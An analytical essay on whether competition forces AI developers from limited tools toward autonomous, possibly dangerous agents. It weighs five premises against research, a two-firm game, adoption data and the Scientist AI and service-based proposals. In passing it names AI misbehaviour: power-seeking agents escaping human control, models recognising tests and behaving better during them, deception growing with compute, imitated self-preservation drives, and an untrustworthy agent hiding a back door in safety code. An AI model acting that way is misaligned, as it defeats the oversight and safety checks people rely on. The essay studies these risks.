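# Competitive pressure and the choice between limited and dangerous AI: the argument and the evidence

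## The argument and what would have to be true

A company developing artificial intelligence (AI) can build a limited system, which stays safe because it is weak or lacks autonomy, or a more powerful one without knowing whether it is safe. One argument for expecting a catastrophe from AI concludes that the developer has no stable safe choice. Rivals and customers press the developer of a limited system to add capability. If it refuses, and a more powerful and more dangerous system is possible, someone else builds that system because it earns more.

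The argument mostly concerns frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) and their successors. Transformative AI is AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A limited system falls short of that level or cannot act by itself. A dangerous system is capable enough to cause a catastrophe and is not known to be safe. A transformative system would not be dangerous in this sense if its developer could show that it was safe, and there would then be no safety reason to hold it back.

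People who accept some version of the argument differ a good deal in how sure they are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of human extinction from AI, describes "a high likelihood of catastrophe" on the default path. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) compares the AI race to the nuclear arms race, in which taking part served each side's short-term interest but left everybody worse off. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) went through the case step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and estimated about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

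The part of the case that concerns competition comes down to five premises:

1. A limited system leaves large gains unclaimed.
2. The systems that claim those gains are more dangerous.
3. The gains go to the developer, while most of the harm falls on others.
4. A developer that holds back loses to one that does not.
5. No rule, liability or agreement changes this.

Developers would have little temptation to build dangerous systems if limited ones earned nearly as much, and building the more profitable systems would do no harm if they were no more dangerous. The remaining premises explain why developers who see the danger would go ahead anyway.

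### The gains and the danger (premises 1 and 2)

Developers can limit themselves to tool AI, which answers, predicts or advises and leaves every action to a person. Or they can build an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on its own. Carlsmith writes about agents that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research or hacking, and that understand how power would affect their plans. He gives three reasons to expect developers to build them. First, they are useful for work such as running a business or a laboratory, which requires choosing actions by their likely results. Second, training one general planner may be cheaper than automating tasks one at a time. Third, planning may emerge in a system trained for something else, such as predicting text.

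Carlsmith counts all of these as incentives. In his example, if people will pay for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table that burns. He puts the probability of strong incentives to build such agents at 80%, assuming they become possible and affordable at all. He bases this estimate mostly on their usefulness, and cites the essayist Gwern Branwen, who thinks the real market demand is for agents.

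Carlsmith has doubts about his estimate, partly because people have often claimed that a machine will need whatever ability humans use for a task, and he thinks the record of such claims is poor. He also sketches how a firm might automate a chief executive's long-term planning without any single agent. One system predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that score well, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks. Together these systems pursue the company's earnings, even though none does so alone, so the firm has made an agent out of tools. People could do some of the steps themselves and act as a check, but as the machines get faster, people slow the process down and the firm has a reason to remove them.

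A cap on capability faces the same problem. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to scale up whatever systems are at the frontier, so a safety method that works only on weak systems becomes outdated unless it helps people find one that works on stronger systems.

Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *AI Systems of Concern*, take the opposite view on premise 1. They plot capability on one axis and "Property X" on the other. Property X is a cluster of traits that includes agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning. Systems high on both axes are in the danger zone, where a developer has to solve alignment first (roughly, get the system to pursue what its designers intend) or risk a catastrophe. They compare this to plotting electricity generating capacity against carbon emissions. A country can have a lot of power without harming the climate if the power is clean.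 In 2023 they rated AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as having little or no Property X, ChatGPT as having a low to medium amount, and Gato, a model that works across many kinds of task, as having a lot.

Matteucci and colleagues argue that most of the benefits people hope for from advanced AI, such as drug discovery, diagnosis, fusion power, food production and art, are available with little Property X. If they are right, premise 1 fails for agents, though a developer could still gain by adding raw capability. Scientist AI, a later design for a powerful system that is not an agent, depends on a similar hope. The support for the claim is rather thin. They reason that wherever people have already made progress together, people with low-X tools should make more progress, and faster. That may well be true, but it leaves open whether the tools will be as cheap for a company as an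 agent.

They also concede that limits would hurt in long-term strategic and financial planning, national security, military operations and autonomous scientific discovery. A lead over a rival seems to be worth most in these fields. So even if the world could get most of the benefits of AI without agents, a few buyers, including armies, might still pay almost anything for an agent.

The best evidence for premise 1 would be buyers who could use either a limited system or a more autonomous one for the same job, and who kept paying extra for the autonomous one. If that premium disappeared, or if tools with a person approving each step finished the same jobs at about the same cost, that would count against the premise. A frontier developer's revenue is limited evidence because it doesn't show which feature customers are paying for.

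The alignment tax is the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Premise 2 requires this tax to stay well above zero for the most valuable systems. Carlsmith finds that plausible on general grounds, since it is easier to build a plane that flies than a plane that flies reliably in bad weather. But he also points out that some alignment is part of the product, since a cleaning robot that kills the cat has no market. He worries about the narrower class of systems that behave well enough to sell but not well enough to trust, and he gives a probability of only 40% to the claim that these will be much easier to build than safe ones. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, has doubts about earlier steps in the argument. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an interview with Hear This Idea, she discusses reasons to think that superhuman systems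 may not be strongly goal-directed, or that their goals may not be bad if they are.

The premise would gain support if harmful behaviour increased with capability while safeguards stayed equally strong, or if customers noticed and disliked protective measures. It would be weaker if successive models became both more capable and safer at no extra cost. Good results in a developer's own tests deserve less weight than a good record in use, because a system that understands its situation may recognise a test and behave better during it.

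### Who pays and who falls behind (premises 3 and 4)

The hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A developer that moves fast may raise it for everyone. Some of the extra risk falls on the developer itself, because a catastrophe would ruin its business too. The hazard externality is the part that falls on other people, which the developer therefore does not count.

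Grace gives two examples in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). In the first, a client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The client believes that AI lawyers have bad aims and that the money flowing to them is slowly disempowering humanity. But one more fee adds almost nothing to that harm, and the client is not willing to spend thousands of dollars to avoid it. In the second, someone must either deploy the largest model so far or try to cancel the project. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity. They value humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their own career, which cancelling would badly damage. At 1% odds, cancelling would be worth it only if they valued that future at least a hundred times as much as what they stood to lose. If they also expect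 somebody else to deploy a similar model anyway, cancelling would do even less good.

Neither person in these examples is wicked or misinformed, so telling developers about the danger may not be enough to stop them. Carlsmith agrees about the externality and compares it to carbon emissions, but he notes that an emitter hardly suffers from its own emissions, while a laboratory that released the AI equivalent of an engineered virus might be among the first victims. Companies also pay for smaller disasters. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Premise 3 is therefore weak for accidents that a company survives and has to pay for, but much stronger for harm that arrives decades later or leaves no company to sue.

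Premise 3 is supported by developers who publicly assign a substantial probability to catastrophe and continue anyway, without setting aside money for the victims. Evidence against it would be courts or insurers making developers pay in proportion to the risk, and developers changing their designs to reduce those charges.

Premise 4 concerns competitive pressure, meaning the loss of customers, money, staff or strategic position that a developer expects if it holds back and a rival does not. Carlsmith describes how this pressure might escalate. Time spent on safety is time not spent on capability, so a developer that fears falling behind accepts more risk. Its rivals do the same, which gives the first developer a reason to accept still more. If careful developers refuse to take part, the least careful may end up with the most powerful systems. He adds that drug companies also compete hard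 to be first, but without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market have raised the minimum standard.

Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, objects to describing AI development as an arms race. One side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI. A developer who believed that would have much less to lose by holding back.

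Data showing that a developer lost customers or researchers after a delay, while a rival that did not delay made a matching gain, would strongly support premise 4. A developer's statement that its rivals forced its decision is weak support, since it is also a convenient excuse. Delays that cause only small losses, or customers who move to the more cautious supplier, would count against the premise.

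Even if premise 4 is false, the danger would remain, because a careful company might keep all its customers and still have no effect on what others build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2022 that anyone can make an AI system that is safe because it is weak, as a sponge is, but that this doesn't stop another company from building one that destroys the world six months later. Even if every large developer held off, weaker ones would catch up as chips spread and algorithms improved. He expected five more actors to have the necessary capability within two years of the first. A limited system would solve the problem only if it could prevent all the others from building a dangerous one, and Yudkowsky holds that no system that is safe because it is weak could do this.

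Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, lays out the argument in steps in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He argues that some early developers will be able to build dangerously capable systems, that many others will soon be able to as well, and that with so many able to, some will. His evidence is that other groups matched GPT-3 and ChatGPT in less than ten years, and that plenty of people think alignment is silly. This is a good reason to doubt that one company's restraint is enough, but it holds only if followers stay close behind and at least one of them releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. Readers can check both conditions as new models come out.

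### Rules and agreements (premise 5)

Pacing means developing more slowly than one could, including by pausing, so that safety work can catch up. A developer can do this alone. A common rule limits development by every developer at once, so that nobody loses ground to a rival by obeying it. According to premise 5, no common rule will be adopted in time and stay in force, and neither liability nor voluntary agreement will work in its place.

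This premise has the widest scope, so in principle it is the easiest to refute. A single binding limit that held for years, while the gains from breaking it stayed large, would seriously weaken it. Carlsmith mentions nuclear power and human cloning as technologies that people have used less than a naive look at the incentives would predict. Yudkowsky answers that restraint among powerful actors only gains time unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* also allows that a sufficiently strict and globally enforced ban would break its chain of steps. Bensinger says there that his pessimism rests mostly on how hard the technical problem is and how much a sufficient response would demand, and only in part on a low opinion of governments.

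Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts' mean estimate of the chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm (for example, over a million deaths) in 2025–2030 was 16.6% under business as usual, and 7% if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Saeri and colleagues treat competitive dynamics as a collective-action problem, in which a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden while society at large benefits.

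The experts had to imagine the future policy for themselves, but their opinions still fit poorly with the idea that nothing would help. Premise 5 would be better supported if developers withdrew voluntary promises when a rival moved ahead, or if legislators weakened laws as the gains grew. A rule that binds only some developers is a poor test of the premise, because competition from the rest can undo the rule.

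### Two firms with invented numbers

A small example with invented numbers shows how the premises work together. Two firms each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, whether to build a limited or a dangerous system. If both build limited systems, each earns 10. If only one builds a dangerous system, it earns 30 and the other earns 2. If both build dangerous systems, each earns 15. Each dangerous system independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that destroys both firms' profits. The firms care only about expected profit.

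If both firms choose limited systems, each expects to earn 10. If both choose dangerous systems, neither earns anything unless both systems turn out harmless, so each expects 15(1 − *p*)². If only one chooses a dangerous system, it expects 30(1 − *p*) and its rival expects 2(1 − *p*).

| *p* | Both limited | Both dangerous | Dangerous, rival limited | Limited, rival dangerous | Chance of catastrophe if both are dangerous |
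|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 12.15 | 27 | 1.8 | 19% |
| 0.40 | 10 | 5.4 | 18 | 1.2 | 64% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.94 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.2 | 99% |

Once *p* exceeds about 0.18, 15(1 − *p*)² is less than 10, so both firms do better if both choose limited AI than if both choose dangerous AI. But if its rival chooses limited AI, a firm still does better with dangerous AI as long as 30(1 − *p*) is more than 10, that is, up to a *p* of about 0.67. If its rival chooses dangerous AI, the same is true as long as 15(1 − *p*)² is more than 2(1 − *p*), up to about 0.87. So for any *p* below 0.67, each firm chooses dangerous AI whatever it expects the other to do. The only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, is then for both to choose dangerous AI. At a *p* of 0.4, each firm ends up with 5.4 when it could have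 had 10. Just under 0.67, both still choose dangerous AI, although the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe is close to 89%.

Between 0.67 and 0.87 there are two equilibria, one in which both firms choose limited systems and one in which both choose dangerous ones, because each firm does best by matching the choice it expects from its rival. The firms need only credible assurances from each other to reach the limited equilibrium, whereas between 0.18 and 0.67 they need an enforceable contract. Above 0.87, a firm does best by choosing a limited system whatever its rival does.

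When *p* is below 0.18, both firms do better if both build dangerous systems than if both stay limited. At a *p* of 0.1, each expects 12.15 when both build them, more than mutual restraint would bring, so neither would sign even an enforceable agreement to stop. Outsiders, who are not in the table, bear a 19% chance of catastrophe and receive none of the profit. Only a rule from outside the industry helps them. In this case, a charge of 18 on every dangerous system, payable whether or not anything goes wrong, would be enough. A firm that built a dangerous system while its rival stayed limited would then expect 9, less than the 10 it gets by staying limited, and a firm that built one against a dangerous rival would expect to lose money.

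The example also shows what happens when only premise 4 fails. Let *p* be 0.4, and suppose that a limited firm with a dangerous rival keeps its whole 10 as long as no catastrophe occurs. It expects 6 if it stays limited and 5.4 if it also builds a dangerous system, so it stays limited. The other firm still expects 18 from building a dangerous system, so it builds one. The chance of catastrophe is 40%, down from 64% when both firms build dangerous systems, which illustrates Yudkowsky's point about the sponge. Formal race models include much that this game leaves out, such as each firm's development speed and safety spending.

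## From tools to agents, 2012 to 2026

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI as a safer goal in a critique of the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts the passage. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to take it or ask for another. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data. The tool then explains the calculation to a person, whereas the agent carries out the action. In nearly all the software he knew, programmers could include the calculation and leave out the execution. He expected the same of very capable AI, and thought such a tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

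Karnofsky had already heard the objection that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and wouldn't apply a theory of friendly AI either. He thought the remedy would be security measures to keep people from launching unsafe agents. This is a good answer to the Singularity Institute, which was working on such a theory, but it doesn't refute premise 1 (that a limited system leaves large gains unclaimed), because it gives no reason to think that the racers would be few or that tools would satisfy them. Karnofsky also allowed that a tool might gain some autonomy in collecting data, as its developers stopped reviewing particular steps that had proved reliable.

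### Gwern's two reasons

Four years later, Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents, because agents are better both at acting and at learning and computing.

The first reason is mostly about the person who has to approve each action. Suppose a trading firm takes one second to make a decision, with half of that time used by the machine and half by the person who approves the trade. Even an infinitely fast machine would only double the firm's speed. This is an instance of Amdahl's law: if one step takes a fraction *h* of the original time and doesn't improve, the whole process can never run more than 1/*h* times as fast. The incentive to remove the person also grows as the machine improves. At the start, removing the person would double the firm's speed. Once the machine is ten times as fast, a decision takes 0.55 seconds, the person takes 0.5 seconds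 of that, and removing the person would make the firm eleven times as fast.

Involving people can reduce a system's accuracy as well as its speed. In advanced chess, where players consult a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, including slips of the mouse. He expects users to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse, though he grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow adoption.

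The second reason is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. In a toy problem, a system has to find a cut-off point between 0 and 1, and each example shows only whether one point lies above or below the cut-off. With randomly chosen examples, the system needs on the order of 1,000 to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. If it can choose each point, it needs about ten, because testing the middle of the remaining interval halves it every time. Gwern finds similar gains at many levels. A network can choose which parts of an input to attend to and how long to compute. During training, one algorithm can choose the examples, and another can search for a better network design. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

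He also argues from logic that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by just reporting what it has worked out. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The first reason is a stronger basis for predicting what companies will sell. Most of the choices in the second happen inside a computer during development. A developer could let an algorithm pick its own training examples, or let a program play itself at Go a million times, and still sell a product that only makes recommendations and leaves the decisions to a person. The second reason therefore supports using agent-like methods in the laboratory more than selling agents. It also only partly fits how language models developed. GPT-3 and its early successors got most of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which is how a tool learns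 in Gwern's account. But Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 imitated agents after this training. The text came from people pursuing goals, and a model that could continue it could also produce plans. That made it easier to turn a tool into an agent than Karnofsky's clean division into two steps would suggest.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. In their account a system is more agentic if it:

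- works out for itself how to reach a goal;
- affects the world without a person in between;
- behaves as though it were pursuing a measurable objective;
- makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

The list overlaps a good deal with Property X. They give five reasons to expect more agency. Agents save labour and may find solutions that no person would have specified. An army that adopts them may force its adversaries to follow. Researchers and countries want the prestige of building them. Hardly any regulation restricted them in 2023. Finally, like Carlsmith, they think agency may emerge without anyone intending it.

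Only some of these reasons involve competitive pressure. The military reason depends on there being a rival, but a monopolist would also want to save labour, a curious researcher would carry on without competitors, and agency could emerge without anyone having a motive to build it. So a shift from tools to agents could happen for reasons that have little to do with racing, and a rule that only removed the race would leave those reasons in place. Chan and colleagues also consider whether frequent failures might deter buyers, but they think this barrier is weak compared with the hype and money behind the systems.

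### A world of tools and a world of agents

None of these arguments says how large the gains from autonomy would be. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates them for a whole economy by comparing a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which it can replace them. Output *Y* in the two worlds is:

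- Tool World: *Y* = *K*^α (*A* × *L*)^(1−α)
- Agent World: *Y* = *K*^α (*A* × (*L* + ω*N*))^(1−α)

Here *K* is physical capital, *A* the level of technology, *L* the number of human workers and *N* the number of AI agents. One agent does the work of ω people, and α, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, determines how much output depends on capital. The number of agents rises with the stock of computing hardware, which grows with investment and as the price of hardware falls by 15% a year until it reaches a floor. From some year between 2026 and 2030, cheap hardware can also make the number of agents grow faster than the stock of hardware.

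Technology advances through research, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, agents do research themselves, so the number of researchers no longer depends on the size of the human population.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain quantities from wide ranges. The economy grew by an average of 2.0% a year with tools and 5.8% with agents, against 1.8% with no AI. The median gap between tools and agents was 2.6 percentage points. By 2045 the economy with agents was on average about 3.6 times as large as the economy with tools. A minority of runs with explosive growth raised that average. Twenty years of steady growth at 5.8% instead of 2.0% would make an economy only about 2.1 times as large, and growth at 4.6%, the median rate with agents, would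 make it about 1.7 times as large. Growth was faster with tools in roughly 2% of the runs, by about 0.1 percentage points a year, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

Sytsma acknowledges that his model's design almost guarantees slower growth in Tool World, because the number of people limits growth only in that world. He also assumes that the agents are safe, that they can substitute perfectly for human workers, and that the transition causes no disruption. If people and AI need each other to get work done, he expects much less growth in Agent World. Even with these assumptions in favour of agents, he calculates that safety benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP would justify staying with tools until 2045. He calls this a relatively modest threshold, which seems right if agents carry any serious chance of catastrophe.

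But no company faces that choice on society's behalf. Sytsma's model contains no firms, so it leaves out competition. A gain to the economy may go to customers, to their customers, or to people who use an idea years later, rather than to the company that produced it. Suppose a job costs a customer $100 in wages. A tool cuts that to $60, and an agent that costs $10 to run does the whole job. If two developers sell equally good agents, competition pushes the price down towards $10, so the customer keeps nearly all of the $90 saving and the developers make almost no profit. A third developer that offers only the tool will lose the customer even if it gives the tool away, because the customer would still have to pay $60 in wages.

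So developers can be under heavy pressure to build agents without profiting much from them. A slightly better agent can also take a whole market from a rival while adding almost nothing to GDP. Sytsma's figures give governments a reason to want agents, but they are only weak evidence for premise 1, which concerns what a developer would gain.

### What developers built and what buyers got

ChatGPT could only answer in text when OpenAI released it in late 2022. By the time Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023, OpenAI had added plug-ins that connected it to Gmail and a web browser. By then AutoGPT, a program from outside OpenAI, was also calling GPT-4 repeatedly to carry out tasks on people's computers. A developer that sold only a tool could therefore expect its customers to turn it into an agent.

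Agents first spread widely in programming. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that can start their own line of work in a project and submit changes to it. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found that such agents came into use very quickly in the first half of 2025. Their June 2026 follow-up, summarised in Vaughan's *Agentic Very Much* (2026), found that adoption in new projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, was more than twice what they had measured about six months earlier. They believe that their method still misses a good deal of agent activity. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a running count of public activity on GitHub, found an agent's mark on 32.5% of sampled pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) up to 27 September 2026.

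All this is strong evidence that people use agents when they can get them, but weaker evidence that developers lose customers if they don't offer agents, as premise 4 requires. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub all offer coding agents, so there is no comparable tools-only company whose losses could be measured.

Outside programming, adoption of AI agents is more mixed. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the consulting firm McKinsey's yearly survey. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%. The survey drew 1,719 responses in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, and few respondents reported scaling agents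 in any single business function: 12% in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

The same survey found that only 37% of respondents could point to any effect of AI on their organisation's profit before interest and tax, compared with 39% in the previous edition, as IT Brief Australia reported. So large organisations considerably expanded their use of agents in a year when the share reporting any effect on profit did not grow. They may expect later gains, they may be buying because everybody else is, or competition may be passing the savings on to customers, as in the example of the $100 job. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and its profit question covers all AI, not just agents. In the short run, the developer gets paid whichever explanation is right. But if the gains never arrive, buyers will presumably stop paying, and premise 1 would then look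 much weaker than adoption figures suggest.

Data on programmers help to explain the gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But releases, the versions that go out to users, rose by only about 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

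Their explanation is that production moves only as fast as its slowest step. AI writes the code, but people still have to decide what is worth building, then check and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which makes the two mostly complements. When AI effort becomes 1% cheaper relative to human effort, its use per unit of human effort rises by only about 0.25%.

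This is the slow human step in Gwern's argument, and it can be read in two ways. For now, the people in the chain limit what an agent is worth, which counts against large gains from autonomy. But they are also why a faster agent would be worth much more if companies could do without them. If companies automate review and release as well and their output then rises, Gwern was right about the direction. If they try it and quality drops, or if too few users have time for another app, more autonomy will bring in little extra money.

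### How much autonomy buyers want

Many designs are possible between a system that only gives advice and one that acts without supervision. High-frequency trading firms, for instance, let software trade by itself but tightly restrict what it can do. If most buyers want something in between, a developer could stop there and lose very little.

Figures from Demirer and colleagues offer some support for this. Moving from autocomplete to an interactive agent raised a developer's commits from 1.4 to 2.4 times the original level, a gain of about 71%. Moving from an interactive agent to an autonomous one raised them to 2.8 times, a gain of 17%. The last increase in autonomy therefore added the least, although autonomous agents are the newest of the three tools and people may still be learning to use them.

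Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on how people supervise agents. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells a coding agent, Claude Code, so it has an interest in customers seeing agents as useful and well supervised. It analysed Claude Code sessions and about a million actions that Claude took when called by customers' own software. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of those actions, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Half of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds.

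A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions on how to carry out the plan. The study excludes non-interactive use, in which nobody directs the agent from one prompt to the next. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity, so the human share of decisions across all use is probably lower.

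The trends fit less well with the idea of a stable middle. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they had stopped checking every step and were watching for trouble instead. Humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

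Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work changed most. The 99.9th percentile rose from just under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was gradual and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that people were using autonomy the models already had. If so, users' caution or habits had been limiting autonomy, and these can change without any technical progress.

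Claude Code users who decide whether to approve each action are choosing between more and less autonomy for the same job, which is close to the comparison that would test premise 1. They moved towards more autonomy. But both options cost the same, so we can't tell from their choice what they would pay for the extra autonomy, and even experienced users declined full automatic approval in more than half of their sessions. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so part of the rise is people changing a setting. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting to begin with.

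Most buyers at any given time seem to want moderate autonomy, but the amount they consider moderate has been increasing. They drop a check when it no longer seems worth the trouble, much as Karnofsky imagined for data collection, and this has no obvious stopping point. Still, a few months of data from one company can't show that the trend will continue indefinitely. There would be stronger evidence that demand had settled at a moderate level if experienced users doing the same kind of work stopped handing over more of it as models improved.

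In Sytsma's simulations, growth improved only marginally in runs where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, and most of the benefit came in runs where they made up more than 90%. These results don't establish that a country using agents in moderation would miss most of the benefit, because Sytsma didn't vary the share of agents by itself. The share was high in the runs where agents were cheap, plentiful and good at research, and those economies would have grown fast for the same reasons.

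### Autonomous and dangerous are different things

An agent can work alone for hours on something harmless. Anthropic had Claude rate groups of similar actions from 1 to 10, once for autonomy and once for risk. Sending meeting reminders got 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory got 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. The clearest case involved hiding code that steals access keys, and Anthropic suspects that much of that activity was testing.

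The ratings cover single actions, but a catastrophe might come from a long series of steps that each look harmless. Agents also caused several security incidents in 2026. Still, most of the agents that spread in these years wrote and repaired software with a person nearby, so their success is not evidence that buyers prefer a system capable of causing a catastrophe. Their success does support the part of premise 1 that concerns autonomy. It is fairly strong evidence about the direction of demand and weak evidence about the size of the gain. Premise 2, that the more profitable systems are more dangerous, needs separate evidence.

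Even the support for premise 1 is uncertain, because the models became more capable and more autonomous at the same time, and buyers may have wanted mainly the capability. Finding out would require offering them a system as capable as the best agents but much less autonomous, which is roughly what the designers of Scientist AI hope to build.

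## Proposals for powerful AI that is not an agent

Scientist AI is a design for a system that could equal the best agents in knowledge and reasoning but would have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, leads the work. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he thinks people don't need agents to get the rewards of AI. If he is right, premise 2 (that the systems that bring the large gains are more dangerous) is much weaker, because a developer could earn most of the money with a safer system.

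### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the world to another. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a program that only estimates which label fits a picture is not. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one should remove most of the danger.

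Their design keeps the intelligence but aims to eliminate goals altogether and limits the affordances to reporting a probability. By their argument, either restriction should be enough, but they use both because agency comes in degrees and one safeguard might fail. Today's chatbots wouldn't qualify as non-agents. A model that has only learned to continue human text has no goals in this sense, but developers then train it on people's approval, which gives it some. Imitating people may also give it human drives such as self-preservation.

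The system has two components. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, written as statements of cause and effect. A theory gets more weight if it makes the data more probable and if it is shorter. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior probability. An inference machine then estimates the probability of a possible answer to a question by averaging over the theories according to their weights.

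Suppose, with invented numbers, that two theories of how a new drug affects the liver are equally short and fit the data equally well. One implies a 2% chance of serious harm and the other 40%, so the average is 21%. Ordinary training may settle on either theory, and a model that settled on the first would confidently report 2%. Anyone deciding whether to test the drug on people would much rather have the average.

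No computer can list every theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the average from examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go. The rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, which can practise on as many games as the computer can generate. The training has a single best solution, and more computing should bring the network closer to it. That would reverse the pattern they see in current models, which tend to become more deceptive with more computing. But the guarantee holds only with unlimited computing. By 2025 researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

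The system also has to separate "someone wrote X" from "X is true". The training data show that a person made a claim. They may have made it because it is true, or because they were mistaken, flattering someone or acting in their own interest. The inference machine estimates how likely the claim is to be true rather than how likely people are to repeat it.

Bengio and colleagues propose three uses:

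1. **Research.** The system keeps several competing theories and suggests the experiment most likely to narrow them down. People carry it out and add the result to the data.
2. **A check on agents.** Before an agent acts, the system estimates the probability of harm under every plausible reading of the safety rules, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.
3. **Safety research.** The system helps people find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. An untrustworthy agent given this job might hide a back door in the code.

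Scientist AI could replace an agent only when it is used for scientific research. As a check, it would be added to agents that somebody has already built, and using it for safety research may lead to more agents being built. So even if everything works, Scientist AI would replace agents in some markets, and in others it would make them more expensive and, hopefully, safer.

### Separate services and narrow systems

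In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler proposed that a growing collection of specialised systems could do the work that people usually imagine a single superintelligent agent doing. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. Each service has a bounded task and limited resources. One might translate documents, for example, and another design circuits. Some services develop new services, so AI research speeds up without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler allows a service to behave like an agent within its task, as a delivery planner does.

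The weak point of Drexler's proposal is the connection between services. A firm that links the services and removes the people between them would get an agent made out of tools, much like Carlsmith's automated chief executive. Drexler expected that by then people would have very capable services to help them manage such agents. That may reduce the danger, but it gives the firm no reason to keep people between the services.

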